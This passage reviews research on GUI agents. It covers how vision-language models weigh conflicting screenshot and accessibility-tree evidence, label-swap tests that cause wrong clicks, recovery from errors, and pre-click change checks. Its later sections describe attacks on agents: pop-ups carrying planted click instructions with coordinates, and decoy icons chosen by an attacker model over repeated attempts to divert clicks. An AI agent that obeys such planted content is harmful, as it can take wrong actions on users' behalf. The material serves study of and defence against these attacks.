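The router head helped the model report whichever source the question asked for. Multiplying by 10 takes a head far outside its normal range, so these results show that each head can shift the answer, but they don't show how much it normally does. On CIFAR-10, the stronger picture head raised accuracy only from 34.5% to 47.5%, so that head was far from the whole cause.

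Zhang and colleagues claimed that models process the evidence in a screenshot and then override it. Hua and colleagues' results make that more plausible, since their models encoded both the picture and the text even when reporting the wrong one. But their pictures showed animals and objects, which may be easier for a model to encode than a small word on a web page.

### Separating evidence from preference

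How often a model follows text over a picture depends on both how clearly it can read each source and how much it favours one kind of source. In *When Modalities Conflict*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) separated these factors using coloured shapes and false descriptions of varying difficulty. They first measured each model's uncertainty with the picture alone and with the text alone. All six models followed the text less often as their uncertainty about it rose relative to their uncertainty about the picture.

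The researchers then found each model's balance point, the difference in uncertainty at which it followed both sources equally often. By this measure, Qwen2.5-VL had a stronger preference for pictures than Qwen2-VL. Qwen2-VL followed pictures more often only because more of these pictures were easy for it.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, turned this idea into a formula that predicts individual answers:

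s = β_T · e_T + β_V · e_V + π

The score s measures how strongly the model favors the text's answer over the picture's. The model weights the text evidence, e_T, by β_T and the picture evidence, e_V, by β_V. The prior, π, is the model's preference given only the question.

All the evidence is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. Zero means the answers are equally likely, positive numbers favour the text's answer and negative numbers favour the picture's. The probability of the text's answer is

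P = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

where e is the constant 2.718.

Suppose the rail app's structure lists an old fare of £12.40 and the screenshot shows £17.90. In this invented example, the text evidence is +3, the picture evidence is −2, the text weight is 1, the picture weight is 1.4, and there is no prior. The score is

1 × 3 + 1.4 × (−2) + 0 = 0.2

which gives £12.40 a probability of about 55%. The text is slightly ahead even though the picture has the greater weight. With equal weights of 1, the score would be 1 and the probability about 73%, so the preference for pictures does help, but not enough.

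Now suppose blur weakens the picture evidence to −0.5. The score becomes 3 − 0.7 = 2.3, and the probability of £12.40 rises to about 91%. With the blurred picture alone, the model would still favour £17.90, at about 62%. It would therefore choose the right fare from the picture alone and the wrong one when the structure is added, which is what the Perception-Fusion Gap counts. The formula can produce this gap without any special preference for text.

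The formula also explains why a model can switch to the text well before it loses the ability to read the picture. In the example, the model follows the text once the picture evidence is weaker than about −2.14, but with the picture alone it answers correctly until that evidence reaches zero. *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026) found a similar pattern. As the researchers degraded the images, accuracy with the image alone fell gradually, while conflicting text caused a much sharper switch to the text's answer. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models stopped correcting a false count in the prompt as the number of objects in the picture grew. This would fit the formula if larger groups give weaker evidence of the exact number.

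### How the researchers measured each part

Barua and colleagues gave each model the same question in four forms and compared the probabilities of the same two answers each time:

- The question alone gives the prior, π.
- The question and text give a score from which they subtract π to get e_T.
- The question and picture give a score from which they subtract π to get e_V.
- The question, text and picture together give the actual preference, s, which the formula has to predict.

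Each score is the average log-probability per token of the text's answer minus that of the picture's answer. Averaging avoids penalizing an answer for having more tokens. The researchers fit only the two weights to the data, separately for each model and dataset.

The sum comes from Bayes' rule, which adds the log-odds from new evidence to the prior log-odds. The text and the picture can each contribute a separate term if the model treats them as independent once the answer is known. In the rail app, this would mean that if the fare is known to be £17.90, the structure's contents give no further clue about what the screenshot shows. Both weights would be 1 if each source had the same effect in combination as alone. The formula allows other weights but assumes that each one stays constant across a dataset.

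The test used 2,765 conflicts from scanned documents, everyday photographs and real-world scenes, many of them with Deng and colleagues' false passages. The researchers combined six levels of blur in the pictures with six levels of word replacement in the text, from none of the words to all of them, which gave 36 combinations. They fit the weights on the 11 combinations where at most one source was degraded, then used them to predict the answers to new questions on the other 25, where both were degraded.

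They also compared the formula with four rivals. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the models' preferences that each rule predicts, averaged over the three datasets:

| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma3-4B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow only the more confident source | 0.609 | 0.452 | 0.472 | 0.592 |
| Add the evidence with both weights at 1 | 0.717 | 0.477 | 0.504 | 0.625 |
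| Add the evidence with fitted weights | 0.852 | 0.800 | 0.692 | 0.860 |
| Also let each source change the other's effect | 0.851 | 0.801 | 0.690 | 0.860 |
| Also fit a weight for the prior and a constant | 0.852 | 0.817 | 0.690 | 0.866 |

The first rule performed poorly, which suggests that the models combine the two sources rather than use only one. Fitting the weights improved predictions substantially, which supports giving text and pictures different weights. Letting one source change the other's effect added almost nothing, which supports the independence assumption. In a separate comparison that used all 36 combinations for fitting, a random forest, which is a much more flexible prediction method, improved R² by at most 0.015.

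The prior fits Bayes' rule less well. Qwen3.5-4B gave it only 53% to 66% of the implied weight, though correcting for this barely improved the predictions. Gemma3-4B also had a lower R², with about 30% of the variation unexplained.

In a harder test, the researchers weakened the evidence in a different way, blacking out parts of the picture and rewriting the text to be vaguer but still fluent. They measured the evidence again but kept the old weights. For each of the four models, R² came within 0.021 of what newly fitted weights achieved, so the weights seem to capture something fairly stable about a model on a given dataset.

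These scores compare two supplied answers, so they don't measure what a model would write freely. As a check, Barua and colleagues let the models reason and then choose between the two answers in a multiple-choice question. They kept the 75% to 80% of cases where the choice didn't depend on the order of the options. The formula's target score, s, predicted the chosen answer in 75% to 82% of those cases, and in 82% to 94% of the third of them with the strongest preferences. The score is a reasonable guide to the models' answers, but it is less reliable when the preference is weak.

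### Stronger text or a greater weight?

The researchers repeated the test with three larger models. The ranges below cover the three datasets, and the last column compares the average strength of the evidence when neither source was degraded:

| Model | Text weight | Picture weight | Text weight ÷ picture weight | Text evidence ÷ picture evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.83–0.86 | 0.59–0.78 | 1.06–1.45 | 1.4–2.7 |
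| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.70–0.80 | 0.70–0.82 | 0.97–1.03 | 1.2–2.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.43–0.54 | 0.71–0.82 | 0.56–0.68 | 1.4–2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.47–0.61 | 0.81–0.90 | 0.58–0.68 | 1.5–3.4 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.70–0.77 | 0.61–0.75 | 0.96–1.27 | 1.4–3.8 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.60–0.74 | 0.71–0.86 | 0.80–0.90 | 1.3–3.0 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.46–0.60 | 0.77–0.93 | 0.56–0.65 | 1.9–3.1 |

The text was the stronger evidence for every model on every dataset, but four of the seven models always weighted the picture more heavily. Qwen3.5-4B's measured results on the real-world scenes show the same pattern as the invented example. Its evidence averaged 4.77 for the text and −1.65 for the picture. After weighting, the text contributed 2.27 and the picture −1.17, so the text had the larger effect even though the picture's weight was about 1.5 times as large.

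"Blind faith in text" seems to be less a fixed bias than a result of how researchers build the tests. Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o write passages with enough information to answer the question without the picture. A model can use a sentence that states the answer more easily than it can find and interpret the relevant part of a photograph.

Some of the models also couldn't read the pictures well. The models favoured the intended answer in 92% to 96% of cases when given only the text and in 69% to 91% when given only the picture, depending on the model and dataset. Barua and colleagues shrank every picture to about 276,000 pixels, which removed roughly 93% of the pixels in an average document scan. That kept the datasets comparable but probably weakened the evidence from fine print.

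The weights are less certain than they appear in the table, because noise in the measured evidence for individual questions can make a weight look too small. When the researchers fitted the formula to averages instead, most of the apparent preferences for text in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Gemma3-4B shrank or disappeared. Only Qwen2.5-VL-3B on everyday photographs clearly favoured text in both fits. Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V-Flash still gave more weight to pictures.

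*When Modalities Conflict* found a clear preference for pictures in Qwen2.5-VL, whereas the weights for pictures and text here are roughly equal or lean toward text. The two papers define preference differently and use different images, so neither result refutes the other. Still, a model's weights on one kind of task may not predict its weights on another well.

Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) give a stronger reason for that caution in *Which Source Wins?*. They made either the picture or the text harder to read and measured how far each model moved towards the clear source. On arithmetic problems, five of six open models moved more when the text was degraded, but on 229 conflicts between a chart and a written report, all six moved more when the chart was degraded. The reversal remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each change reduced accuracy when the model had only that source.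 GPT-5.6-Luna, a more recent closed model, showed the same reversal, and Gemini-3.5-Flash matched the result on charts.

### What this would predict for GUI agents

Barua and colleagues tested mostly small models on question answering, not on operating an interface, so applying their formula to GUI agents is an inference. The formula does fit much of Experiment 3. An exact value in the structure is strong evidence, so it can outweigh a readable screenshot, and the model should follow the screenshot once that value is removed. Tooltips and other descriptive text are much weaker evidence, so they should rarely mislead the model.

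The formula would also predict that agents follow the structure more when the relevant part of the screen is small or hard to read. Shrinking a screenshot before the model sees it could therefore make an old fare in the structure more harmful, even if the model can still read the new fare from the picture alone. Showing the price in larger type or using a sharper screenshot should reduce the problem. An agent that gives pictures more weight should do better on average but could still fail when the text evidence is strong enough.

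But evidence that is strong in this sense can still be untrustworthy. In these experiments, the researchers weakened text by scrambling it or making it vague, which a model can detect from the text itself. An outdated fare is still clear, so unless something else reveals its age, £12.40 should have the same influence whether the app captured it a moment ago or before the price changed.

The formula has no term for the order of the sources either. Barua and colleagues always put the picture before the text, so their weights might not apply to an agent that receives the text first. The results from Phi3.5 and GPT-5.4 suggest that the text would have more influence in that order.

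Zhang and colleagues' probes could test the account directly, because their conditions already match the four measurements the formula needs. For the open models, researchers could record the probabilities of the two values in each condition, fit the weights on some websites, and check whether those weights predict the answers on others.

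## From a false reading to a wrong click and a failed task

In the tests so far, false text in the structure led models to answer questions incorrectly. Because GUI agents also take actions, Zhang and colleagues measured clicks in two live environments. AndroidWorld is an emulated Android phone with its standard apps, and MiniWoB++ is a set of small scripted tasks in a real web browser.

### Swapping two labels

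In each of 726 tests, the agent received a screenshot and a numbered list of elements with their text and positions. It had to press the element with a given label by answering with its number. The researchers then swapped the text of two entries and left everything else alone. In the rail app, the list might change like this:

| Element | Position | Text before | Text after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | (540, 1820) | Buy | Cancel |
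| 15 | (540, 1940) | Cancel | Buy |

The screenshot still shows the Buy button at (540, 1820), so the right answer is still 14. An agent that relies on the text in the list answers 15 and presses Cancel.

The three general models almost always made that mistake:

| Environment | Model | Wrong clicks, true list | Wrong clicks, swapped list | Pressed the element with the false label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
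| AndroidWorld | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4% | 96% | 91% |
| | InternVL3-8B | 5% | 98% | 93% |
| | Qwen3-VL-30B | 5% | 91% | 80% |
| MiniWoB++ | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| | InternVL3-8B | 1% | 96% | 95% |
| | Qwen3-VL-30B | 0% | 100% | 98% |

On the phone, the researchers could check where 36 of the wrong taps led, and 25 of those opened a different page than the right tap would have. In the browser, the agents completed 95% to 97% of tasks with a true list and failed 85% to 100% with a swapped one.

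These error rates are far higher than the false-answer rates in Experiment 3, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the structure's value for only 41% of the web-text questions. The way the agent had to answer probably explains much of the difference. To answer 14, an agent that has read the picture correctly must estimate where Buy is, find the entry with the nearest position, and choose it even though its text is "Cancel". Looking for the entry with the text "Buy" is much easier and normally works. When the researchers swapped the positions in the list but left the text true, the error stayed near zero, so the agents were evidently choosing by text.

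A test of GPT-5.4 shows how little a correct reading can help. Zhang and colleagues divided 120 conflicts by whether the model's stated belief matched the picture or the structure, and then looked at its clicks. These counts come from the reported percentages:

| Stated belief | Wrong click | Reported "not found" | Right click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the structure (66) | 43 | 23 | 0 |
| Matched the picture (54) | 14 | 40 | 0 |

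The researchers conclude that the wrong action follows the belief, and wrong clicks were much rarer when the model believed the picture. But the model didn't press the right element in either group. When its belief was correct, it mostly reported that the element was missing instead of making a wrong click, which is safer but still leaves the task undone. The two groups also contain different screens, which may explain some of the gap.

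### How the agent names its target

Zhang and colleagues then kept the model and the phone screens the same and changed only the action format. They ran 256 tests per format:

| Model | Action format | Wrong clicks, true structure | Wrong clicks, false structure | Pressed the element with the false label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | coordinate | 43% | 50% | 11% |
| | identifier | 12% | 84% | 64% |
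| | number | 4% | 95% | 90% |
| | text label | 2% | 100% | 98% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | coordinate | 77% | 93% | 12% |
| | identifier | 12% | 88% | 66% |
| | number | 4% | 97% | 95% |
| | text label | 2% | 100% | 98% |

The more directly a format refers to the text in the structure, the more often the false text decided the click. With text labels, the agent's belief may hardly matter. An agent that reads the screenshot correctly answers `click "Buy"`, but if the software looks for "Buy" in the false structure, it presses Cancel. The 98% is therefore a poor measure of how often the model believed the false text.

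A coordinate refers to a place on the screen, so it doesn't depend on the text in the structure, but the agent has to work out the position. Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed 43% of its targets this way even when it was given no false information. In *D-GARA* (2025), which tests how well GUI agents handle unexpected events, Gemini 2.5's success rate fell by almost 35% when it had to find positions in the screenshot instead of getting them from the interface's XML file.

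Whether coordinates are worth that cost depends on how often the structure is wrong about the target. Let p be the share of clicks where it is. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the expected error rates are

coordinates: 0.43 + 0.07p

numbers: 0.04 + 0.91p

The two are equal when p is about 0.46, so coordinates would produce fewer wrong clicks only if the structure mislabeled the target nearly half the time. Accidentally giving one button another's label is surely much rarer. But the calculation treats all wrong clicks as equally bad, and a near miss on empty space usually does less harm than pressing Cancel.

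### Agents trained to find elements

The balance changes with models that are better at finding things in a picture. Two such models, UGround and Aguvis, produce coordinates, while OS-Atlas produced element numbers in this comparison. All three were built from Qwen2-VL-7B, a general model.

| Model and format | Environment | Right clicks, true structure | Wrong clicks, false structure | Pressed the element with the false label |
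|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGround-7B, coordinate | MiniWoB++ | 94% | 5% | 3% |
| | AndroidWorld | 77% | 36% | 7% |
| Aguvis-7B, coordinate | MiniWoB++ | 89% | 11% | 4% |
| | AndroidWorld | 80% | 20% | 2% |
| OS-Atlas-7B, number | MiniWoB++ | 99% | 100% | 97% |
| | AndroidWorld | 97% | 97% | 96% |

Aguvis had the same error rate with and without the false structure. On the phone screens, it would make fewer wrong clicks than Qwen2.5-VL-7B with numbers once the structure was wrong for roughly 18% of targets, instead of 46%. For UGround in the browser, the break-even point is about 5%.

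OS-Atlas did badly because of the format the researchers gave it, not because of a fixed property of the model. *OS-ATLAS* describes a model trained to turn a screenshot and an instruction into coordinates, and when it answered with coordinates, it pressed the falsely labelled element only 12% of the time. Its 77% error rate with a true structure is surprisingly high for a model trained on this task. The prompt or the coordinate scale may not have matched its training, in which case the test understates how well it can work from the screenshot.

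Both approaches are common. Of the 40 open-source agents that Shao and colleagues examined, 38% get coordinates directly from the screenshot and another 15% add a text reader, detector or separate grounding model. The rest mostly find their targets through an accessibility tree or the DOM.

### Elements that exist only in the structure

Even with coordinates, agents usually act on an element that appears in the structure but not on the screen. Zhang and colleagues added such an element to the structure and asked the agent to act on its label. With coordinates, Qwen2.5-VL-7B acted on the missing element in 84% of tests and OS-Atlas in 100%. With the other formats, the rates were between 94% and 100%.

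This seems to contradict the label swap, where the same two models mostly ignored the false text when they answered with coordinates. The difference is probably that the picture in the swap still showed a button with the requested label, so the agent could aim at it. Here only the list contained the label. The list also gave positions, so the agent could copy one without finding anything in the picture. Copying would explain how OS-Atlas could miss 77% of real targets yet act on every target that was absent from the picture, unless the researchers counted any click as acting on the element.

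The instruction also made the mistake more likely, because it told the agent to use an element that didn't exist. An agent that chose its own next step might ignore the extra entry. The test shows that these models rarely refuse such an instruction, but it doesn't measure how often they would act on a leftover entry in ordinary use.

UGround and Aguvis weren't part of this test. *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do* (2024), which introduced UGround, uses it in an agent that sees only the screenshot, so entries in the structure can't affect that agent. But UGround needs a separate model to plan the task, and if that planner reads the structure, it could still direct UGround to press a button that isn't there.

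A click at the correct coordinate can also reach the wrong element when none of the agent's information is false. Shao and colleagues describe how UI-TARS-desktop, an open-source agent, tried to send a WhatsApp message. It typed the message and clicked where the send button was, but its own transparent status window lay on top and received the click, so the message was never sent.

### One false screen in a longer task

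An agent that presses the wrong button sees a new screen afterwards and might correct itself. To test this, Zhang and colleagues used 62 MiniWoB++ tasks with a limit of six clicks each. They ran every task with a true list throughout, with a swap on every screen, and with a swap on only the first screen. These are the success rates:

| Model | All screens true | Only the first false | All screens false |
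|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84% | 29% | 0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 77% | 29% | 8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 86% | 21% | 11% |

One false screen cost the agents between 48 and 65 points, even though everything they saw afterwards was true. The researchers then looked at the cases where the first click had followed the false text, and separated them by how many steps the task took when all screens were true:

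| Model | Recovered, one-step tasks | Recovered, longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63% | 0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 43% | 3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 41% | 0% |

In a one-step task, the agent could often see that its first click hadn't worked and then press the right element. In tasks with two or more steps, 97% to 100% of those wrong first clicks led to a failed task.

Zhang and colleagues explain that the wrong click changes the page and that later screens with true information don't bring the agent back. They also describe the agent as committing to an "unrecoverable branch", which could instead mean that the wrong click makes success impossible, however well the agent reads the next screen. In 30 of the 62 tasks, the agent had to press buttons in a set order, and pressing the second one first may be impossible to undo. It would help to let a person continue from the pages the wrong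 clicks led to and see how many tasks they could still finish.

The six-click limit probably isn't the main cause in the shortest of these tasks. After one wrong click in a two-step task, the agent has five clicks left, enough to go back and do both steps if the page allows it. The limit could matter more in longer tasks, and an agent on a real website would usually have more attempts. The tasks also involved only clicks, so the result may not hold for work that includes typing or moving between apps.

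Newer agents also have trouble undoing mistakes. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) took desktop tasks that an agent had completed, returned to a point partway through, and led the agent off course. They counted a recovery if the agent got back to the earlier state and replaying the rest of its original actions still completed the task.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had limited success when they simply carried on from the error, and the open model EvoCUA-32B recovered in less than 1% of cases. When the researchers told the agents to go back and showed them the screen to return to, recovery rose by about 18 percentage points on average. The agents' written reasoning suggests that they rarely tried to go back without the instruction. The measure is strict, because it doesn't count an agent as having recovered if it finishes the task by another route. The errors didn't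 come from false text, so we can't tell from these results how the agents would have done in Zhang and colleagues' test.

Telling an agent to go back can also create a new false belief. In one of the study's examples, an agent that had to change a font returned to a screen where a terminal window covered the font menu. It acted as if the menu were still open and tried to scroll through it. The screenshot was accurate, but the agent relied on what it expected to see.

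Sometimes the surrounding software prevents recovery. Shao and colleagues found that 26 of their 40 agents could continue without checking whether their actions had made progress. In one, taking a screenshot closed the drop-down menu the agent had just opened, so the agent reopened it and repeated the cycle indefinitely.

### When the screen changes before the click

An agent can also read a screen correctly and still press the wrong thing because the screen changes during the delay before the click, which averaged 6.51 seconds in Xu's measurements. Xu proposes a check that runs just before each click. The software takes a new screenshot, compares it with the one the agent used, and cancels the click if it finds any of these changes:

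- The square of 160 by 160 pixels around the target looks clearly different.
- More than 0.2% of the pixels elsewhere on the screen have changed.
- A new window has opened with a word such as "warning" or "alert" in its title.

The check adds less than 0.1 seconds, whereas asking a model to look again would add about 5 seconds. It cancelled the click in all 180 trials where Xu had made a visible change to the screen. It raised no false alarms in 30 trials without interference, but with so few trials, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 10%.

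False alarms are likely to be more common on busy pages. Xu set the threshold on a desktop where little moved. On a 1,920 by 1,080 screen, 0.2% is about 4,100 pixels, or a square 64 pixels wide. A single animated advertisement could easily exceed that and stop the agent from clicking anything.

The check can't detect when a page changes what a button does but not how it looks. In 45 trials of that kind, it raised one alarm, which came from unrelated movement in the browser. It could also miss a small visible change that matters. If the fare in the rail app rises from £12.40 to £17.90, only a few digits change, probably far fewer than 4,100 pixels. The first comparison doesn't include the fare unless it is close to the Buy button.

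Cancelling a click also doesn't settle what the agent should do next. Chen and Wang compared three responses to a change on the screen: keeping the original action, running the model again on a new screenshot, and updating only the click position or typed text. The table shows successes out of 100 trials with the model Qwen3.8-27B:

| Change | Keep | Run again | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
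| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps once, then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| Banner moves a button | 0 | not reported | 100 |

Running the model again works when the screen changes once and then stays still. If the target keeps moving, the extra delay of up to 6.1 seconds makes the new answer out of date too. At 2 pixels per second, the delay turned a successful click into a miss.

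Updating takes about a thousandth of a second, but Chen and Wang wrote a separate rule for each kind of task, such as finding the balloon's latest position. Updating also helps only if the original decision is still right. If a banner pushes the Buy button down the screen, the agent only needs the new position, but if the fare rises above £15, it needs to reconsider the purchase.

The action format also matters. A coordinate is wrong as soon as the button moves, and an element number can refer to a different element once the software rebuilds its list. Wang and colleagues describe CUA Driver, a tool that tells agents to refresh the element numbers before they act. With a text label, the software can still find a button that has moved if it looks up the label at the moment of the click, although this format was the most vulnerable to false text. Even a true label such as "Buy" doesn't reliably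 identify the same element later, because another button with that label may have appeared.

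## Experiment 4: decoy icons and distractions in the picture itself

The picture itself can mislead an agent that sees only the screenshot, although a false label in the structure can't. In the rail app, someone might add a small ticket icon near the Buy button. An agent trying to buy a ticket might press the icon, even though it gives no instruction and everything else on the screen stays true.

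The agent might also miss the Buy button because the screen looks unfamiliar. This mistake and clicking a decoy both count as a wrong click, so researchers can only tell them apart by recording where the click landed.

### Pop-ups and adverts in 2024

*Caution for the Environment* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test that separated distracted actions from invalid ones. The researchers made 1,198 simulated screens with harmless but distracting content: pop-up boxes, fake search results, irrelevant products and chat messages. They classed an action as right, as distracted if it followed the added content, or as invalid if it matched nothing the screen offered. They tested ten models from 2023 and 2024. Averaged over the four kinds of screen, GPT-4o was distracted 9.1% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 14.3% and GLM-4v 28.4%.

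An agent can have a low distraction rate because it doesn't notice the wrong options. On the pop-up screens, SeeClick, a model trained to find interface elements, was distracted only 2.2% of the time, but 91.2% of its actions were invalid. When the researchers also gave it a text list of the available actions, its correct actions rose from 6.6% to 78.3% and its distracted ones from 2.2% to 12.4%. With the same list, GPT-4o's distracted actions rose from 6.5% to 26.0%.

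In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) found a much larger effect with five models from 2024. The agents clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps where one appeared. Average task success across all the models and test settings fell from about 35% to 18%, a relative drop of 47%.

Those pop-ups did give instructions, like the misleading text that outsiders can plant in apps and web pages. By default, each one showed a short version of the user's request and an instruction to click at particular coordinates. With GPT-4 Turbo working from screenshots, the click rate was 93% when the text included the coordinates and 11% when it was only "Please click here". The model was probably copying the coordinates, so the 86% is weak evidence of how strongly a picture alone attracts clicks.

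### Adding harmless icons

In *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested icons that contained no instructions. They collected 885 screens from phones, desktops and websites, each with an instruction that identified one element to click. They kept a screen only if UI-TARS-1.5-7B and GUI-Owl-7B, two models trained on graphical interfaces, both hit the target on the unaltered version. Then they pasted ordinary icons from other software onto the screens and tested 19 models.

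A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, chose which icons to add and where. It knew the instruction and the target's position, so the test assumes an attacker who knows what the agent is about to click. The software rejected an icon if it looked too similar to the target or overlapped it too much. The second rule was

shared area / combined area < 0.10

This rule doesn't fully protect a small target. An icon 20 times its size could cover it completely and still pass, because the shared area would be only 5% of the combined area. The prompt steered the choosing model away from overlaps, so such cases were probably rare, but the paper doesn't report how many there were.

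The researchers recorded misses, which are any clicks outside the target, and decoy clicks, which are clicks on one of the added icons. If the agent presses the swap icon in the rail app instead of Buy, that is only a miss. If it presses the added ticket icon, that counts as both a miss and a decoy click.

### How the miss rates build up

The researchers made up to 15 attempts per screen, in five rounds of three. Each attempt added up to three icons. If none of the three attempts in a round caused a miss, the most promising version became the starting point for the next round, so the icons accumulated. UI-TARS-1.5-7B's clicks guided this search, and the researchers then tested the other models with the same icons.

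The table shows the share of screens on which at least one attempt caused a miss. It leaves out screens that a model got wrong without any added icons.

| Model | Chosen icons, after round 1 | Chosen icons, after round 5 | 3 random icons | 15 random icons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.0% | 22.2% | 1.3% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 9.1% | 25.5% | 2.0% | 5.5% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 13.0% | 33.0% | 2.4% | 7.6% |
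| GUI-Owl-7B | 23.9% | 51.7% | 8.5% | 23.4% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 24.6% | 56.5% | 9.3% | 29.3% |

The 22.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the share of screens on which at least one of up to 15 altered versions made the model miss, not the risk on a single altered screen. The 7.0% after the first round also covers three attempts. For a single attempt, the rate was 6.2% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B and 10.9% for GUI-Owl-7B, slightly less than half their first-round rates. If Claude followed the same pattern, its single-attempt rate would be a little over 3%.

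An attacker could still try 15 versions on an open model in private and publish only the one that worked. The cumulative rates don't show how often that version would fool Claude.

The comparison with random icons is also rough, because the researchers matched the two conditions by number of icons instead of number of attempts. Three random icons amount to one or two attempts, so it is fairer to compare them with a single attempt using chosen icons. In that comparison, the miss rates for chosen and random icons are 6.2% and 2.4% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, and 10.9% and 8.5% for GUI-Owl-7B. The chosen icons still caused more misses, but only about 2.6 and 1.3 times as many, compared with 5.5 and 2.8 times in the first-round figures.

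### Misses and decoy clicks

The stronger evidence that the icons misled the models comes from where the clicks landed. These are the shares of screens after all five rounds:

| Model | Missed | Clicked an added icon | Missed but never clicked one | Missed with random icons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 15.3% | 6.9% | 3.2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 33.0% | 23.7% | 9.3% | 7.6% |
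| GUI-Owl-7B | 51.7% | 23.3% | 28.4% | 23.4% |

When the added icons were random, the models almost never clicked them, and their misses were clicks on something else. The last two columns are fairly close, which suggests that the chosen icons caused roughly as many of these other misses as the random icons did, and that most of the additional misses were clicks on the decoys.

GUI-Owl-7B's miss rate was 29.5 percentage points higher than Claude's, but its decoy-click rate was only 8 points higher. Most of the difference in misses therefore comes from GUI-Owl-7B being less reliable in general on changed screens.

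Yang and colleagues also continued with the remaining attempts after a model's first miss on a screen. In these later attempts, UI-TARS-1.5-7B missed about as often with chosen icons (58.2%) as with random ones (57.9%), but it clicked an added icon in 22.7% of attempts with chosen icons and 0.75% with random ones. GUI-Owl-7B clicked an added icon in 16.0% of attempts with icons chosen by testing on that model and 0.45% with random ones.

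The miss rates are probably similar because a screen that has already caused one miss is likely to be difficult, whatever the added icons look like. The paper concludes that the chosen icons are "persistent attractors" that cause the failures. The contrast between 22.7% and 0.75% supports the claim that they attract clicks, but the later attempts weren't exact repeats, because the icons on the screen could change between attempts. Running the same altered screen many times, then replacing the decoy with a plain shape of the same size, would show more directly how much one icon contributes.

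The agent may also have aimed at the target and accidentally hit an icon beside it, but the icon's appearance seems to matter more than its closeness to the target. The researchers tested this indirectly by placing the same icons at random. UI-TARS-1.5-7B still clicked an added icon on 16.3% of screens, compared with 23.7% when the model also chose the positions.

### Which models resisted the decoys

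Among the general Qwen3-VL models, larger ones missed less often. Their miss rate after five rounds fell from 38.5% with 2 billion parameters to 25.5% with 32 billion. Models trained specifically on interfaces didn't follow that pattern consistently. GUI-Owl improved only from 51.7% to 48.7% between its 7B and 32B versions, and OpenCUA got worse, from 51.6% to 56.5%.

The paper suggests that training on interfaces can teach a model to rely on local cues, such as an icon's shape. EvoCUA-32B, the leading open-source agent on OSWorld at the time of the tests, missed on 37.6% of screens, compared with 25.5% for the general Qwen3-VL-32B. The miss rates alone are weak evidence for the paper's suggestion because they include the background errors, but they do show that success on longer tasks is a poor guide to this kind of reliability.

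Miss rates also depend on which model is the attacker. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the icons instead of Qwen3-VL-Plus, UI-TARS-1.5-7B's miss rate rose from 33.0% to 42.4%, and Claude's own rose from 22.2% to 26.9%. Decoys can therefore cause more misses than the tables show.

Some of the models might have done better under other settings. The researchers turned off Claude's reasoning and told it to output only the answer. UI-TARS-1.5-7B and UI-Venus-1.5 also answered without reasoning first, and the researchers removed UI-Venus-1.5's option to refuse. These models might have avoided some of the clicks if they could have reasoned first or reported that they weren't sure. But GUI-Owl-7B did reason first and still missed on 51.7% of screens.

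### Wrong elements on unaltered screens

Agents also press the wrong element when nobody has added a decoy. *ConClick* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 161,640 clicks from ten models on ordinary screens. Depending on the dataset, about 74% to 88% of the wrong clicks hit another element instead of the background. If the clicks had landed at random, the typical figure would have been 23% to 39%.

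Different models often clicked the same wrong element. This happened on 55% to 79% of the screens that at least two models got wrong. Some of the models share a base model, so part of this agreement could come from shared training. But it also fits the decoy tests, where icons chosen by testing on one model worked about equally well on others. Claude missed on 22.2% of screens with the icons chosen on UI-TARS-1.5-7B and 21.9% with those chosen on GUI-Owl-7B.

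These errors can be serious. In an example from *ConClick*, an agent that should press "Review details" on an invoice presses "Pay now" instead. Standard accuracy scores count this mistake the same as a click on the background.

The researchers also trained models on 4,292 pairs of a target and the element that another model had clicked by mistake, mixed with an equal number of ordinary examples. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 54.7% to 66.0%. The gain includes the effect of the ordinary examples, so it doesn't measure how much the pairs alone helped.

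### Harder descriptions with nothing false added

Models can also lose a great deal of accuracy when all the information is true. Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Perturbed*, changed either the instruction or the appearance of the page for 390 steps on websites. A direct instruction named the target, such as "Click on 'Submit' button". A relational one described it by its position next to something else, as in "Click on the button above 'Email'". The table gives the share of clicks that hit the target on the original pages:

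| Model | Direct instruction | Relational instruction | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B | 92.8% | 65.8% | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9% | 45.0% | 41.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0% | 35.0% | 56.0 |

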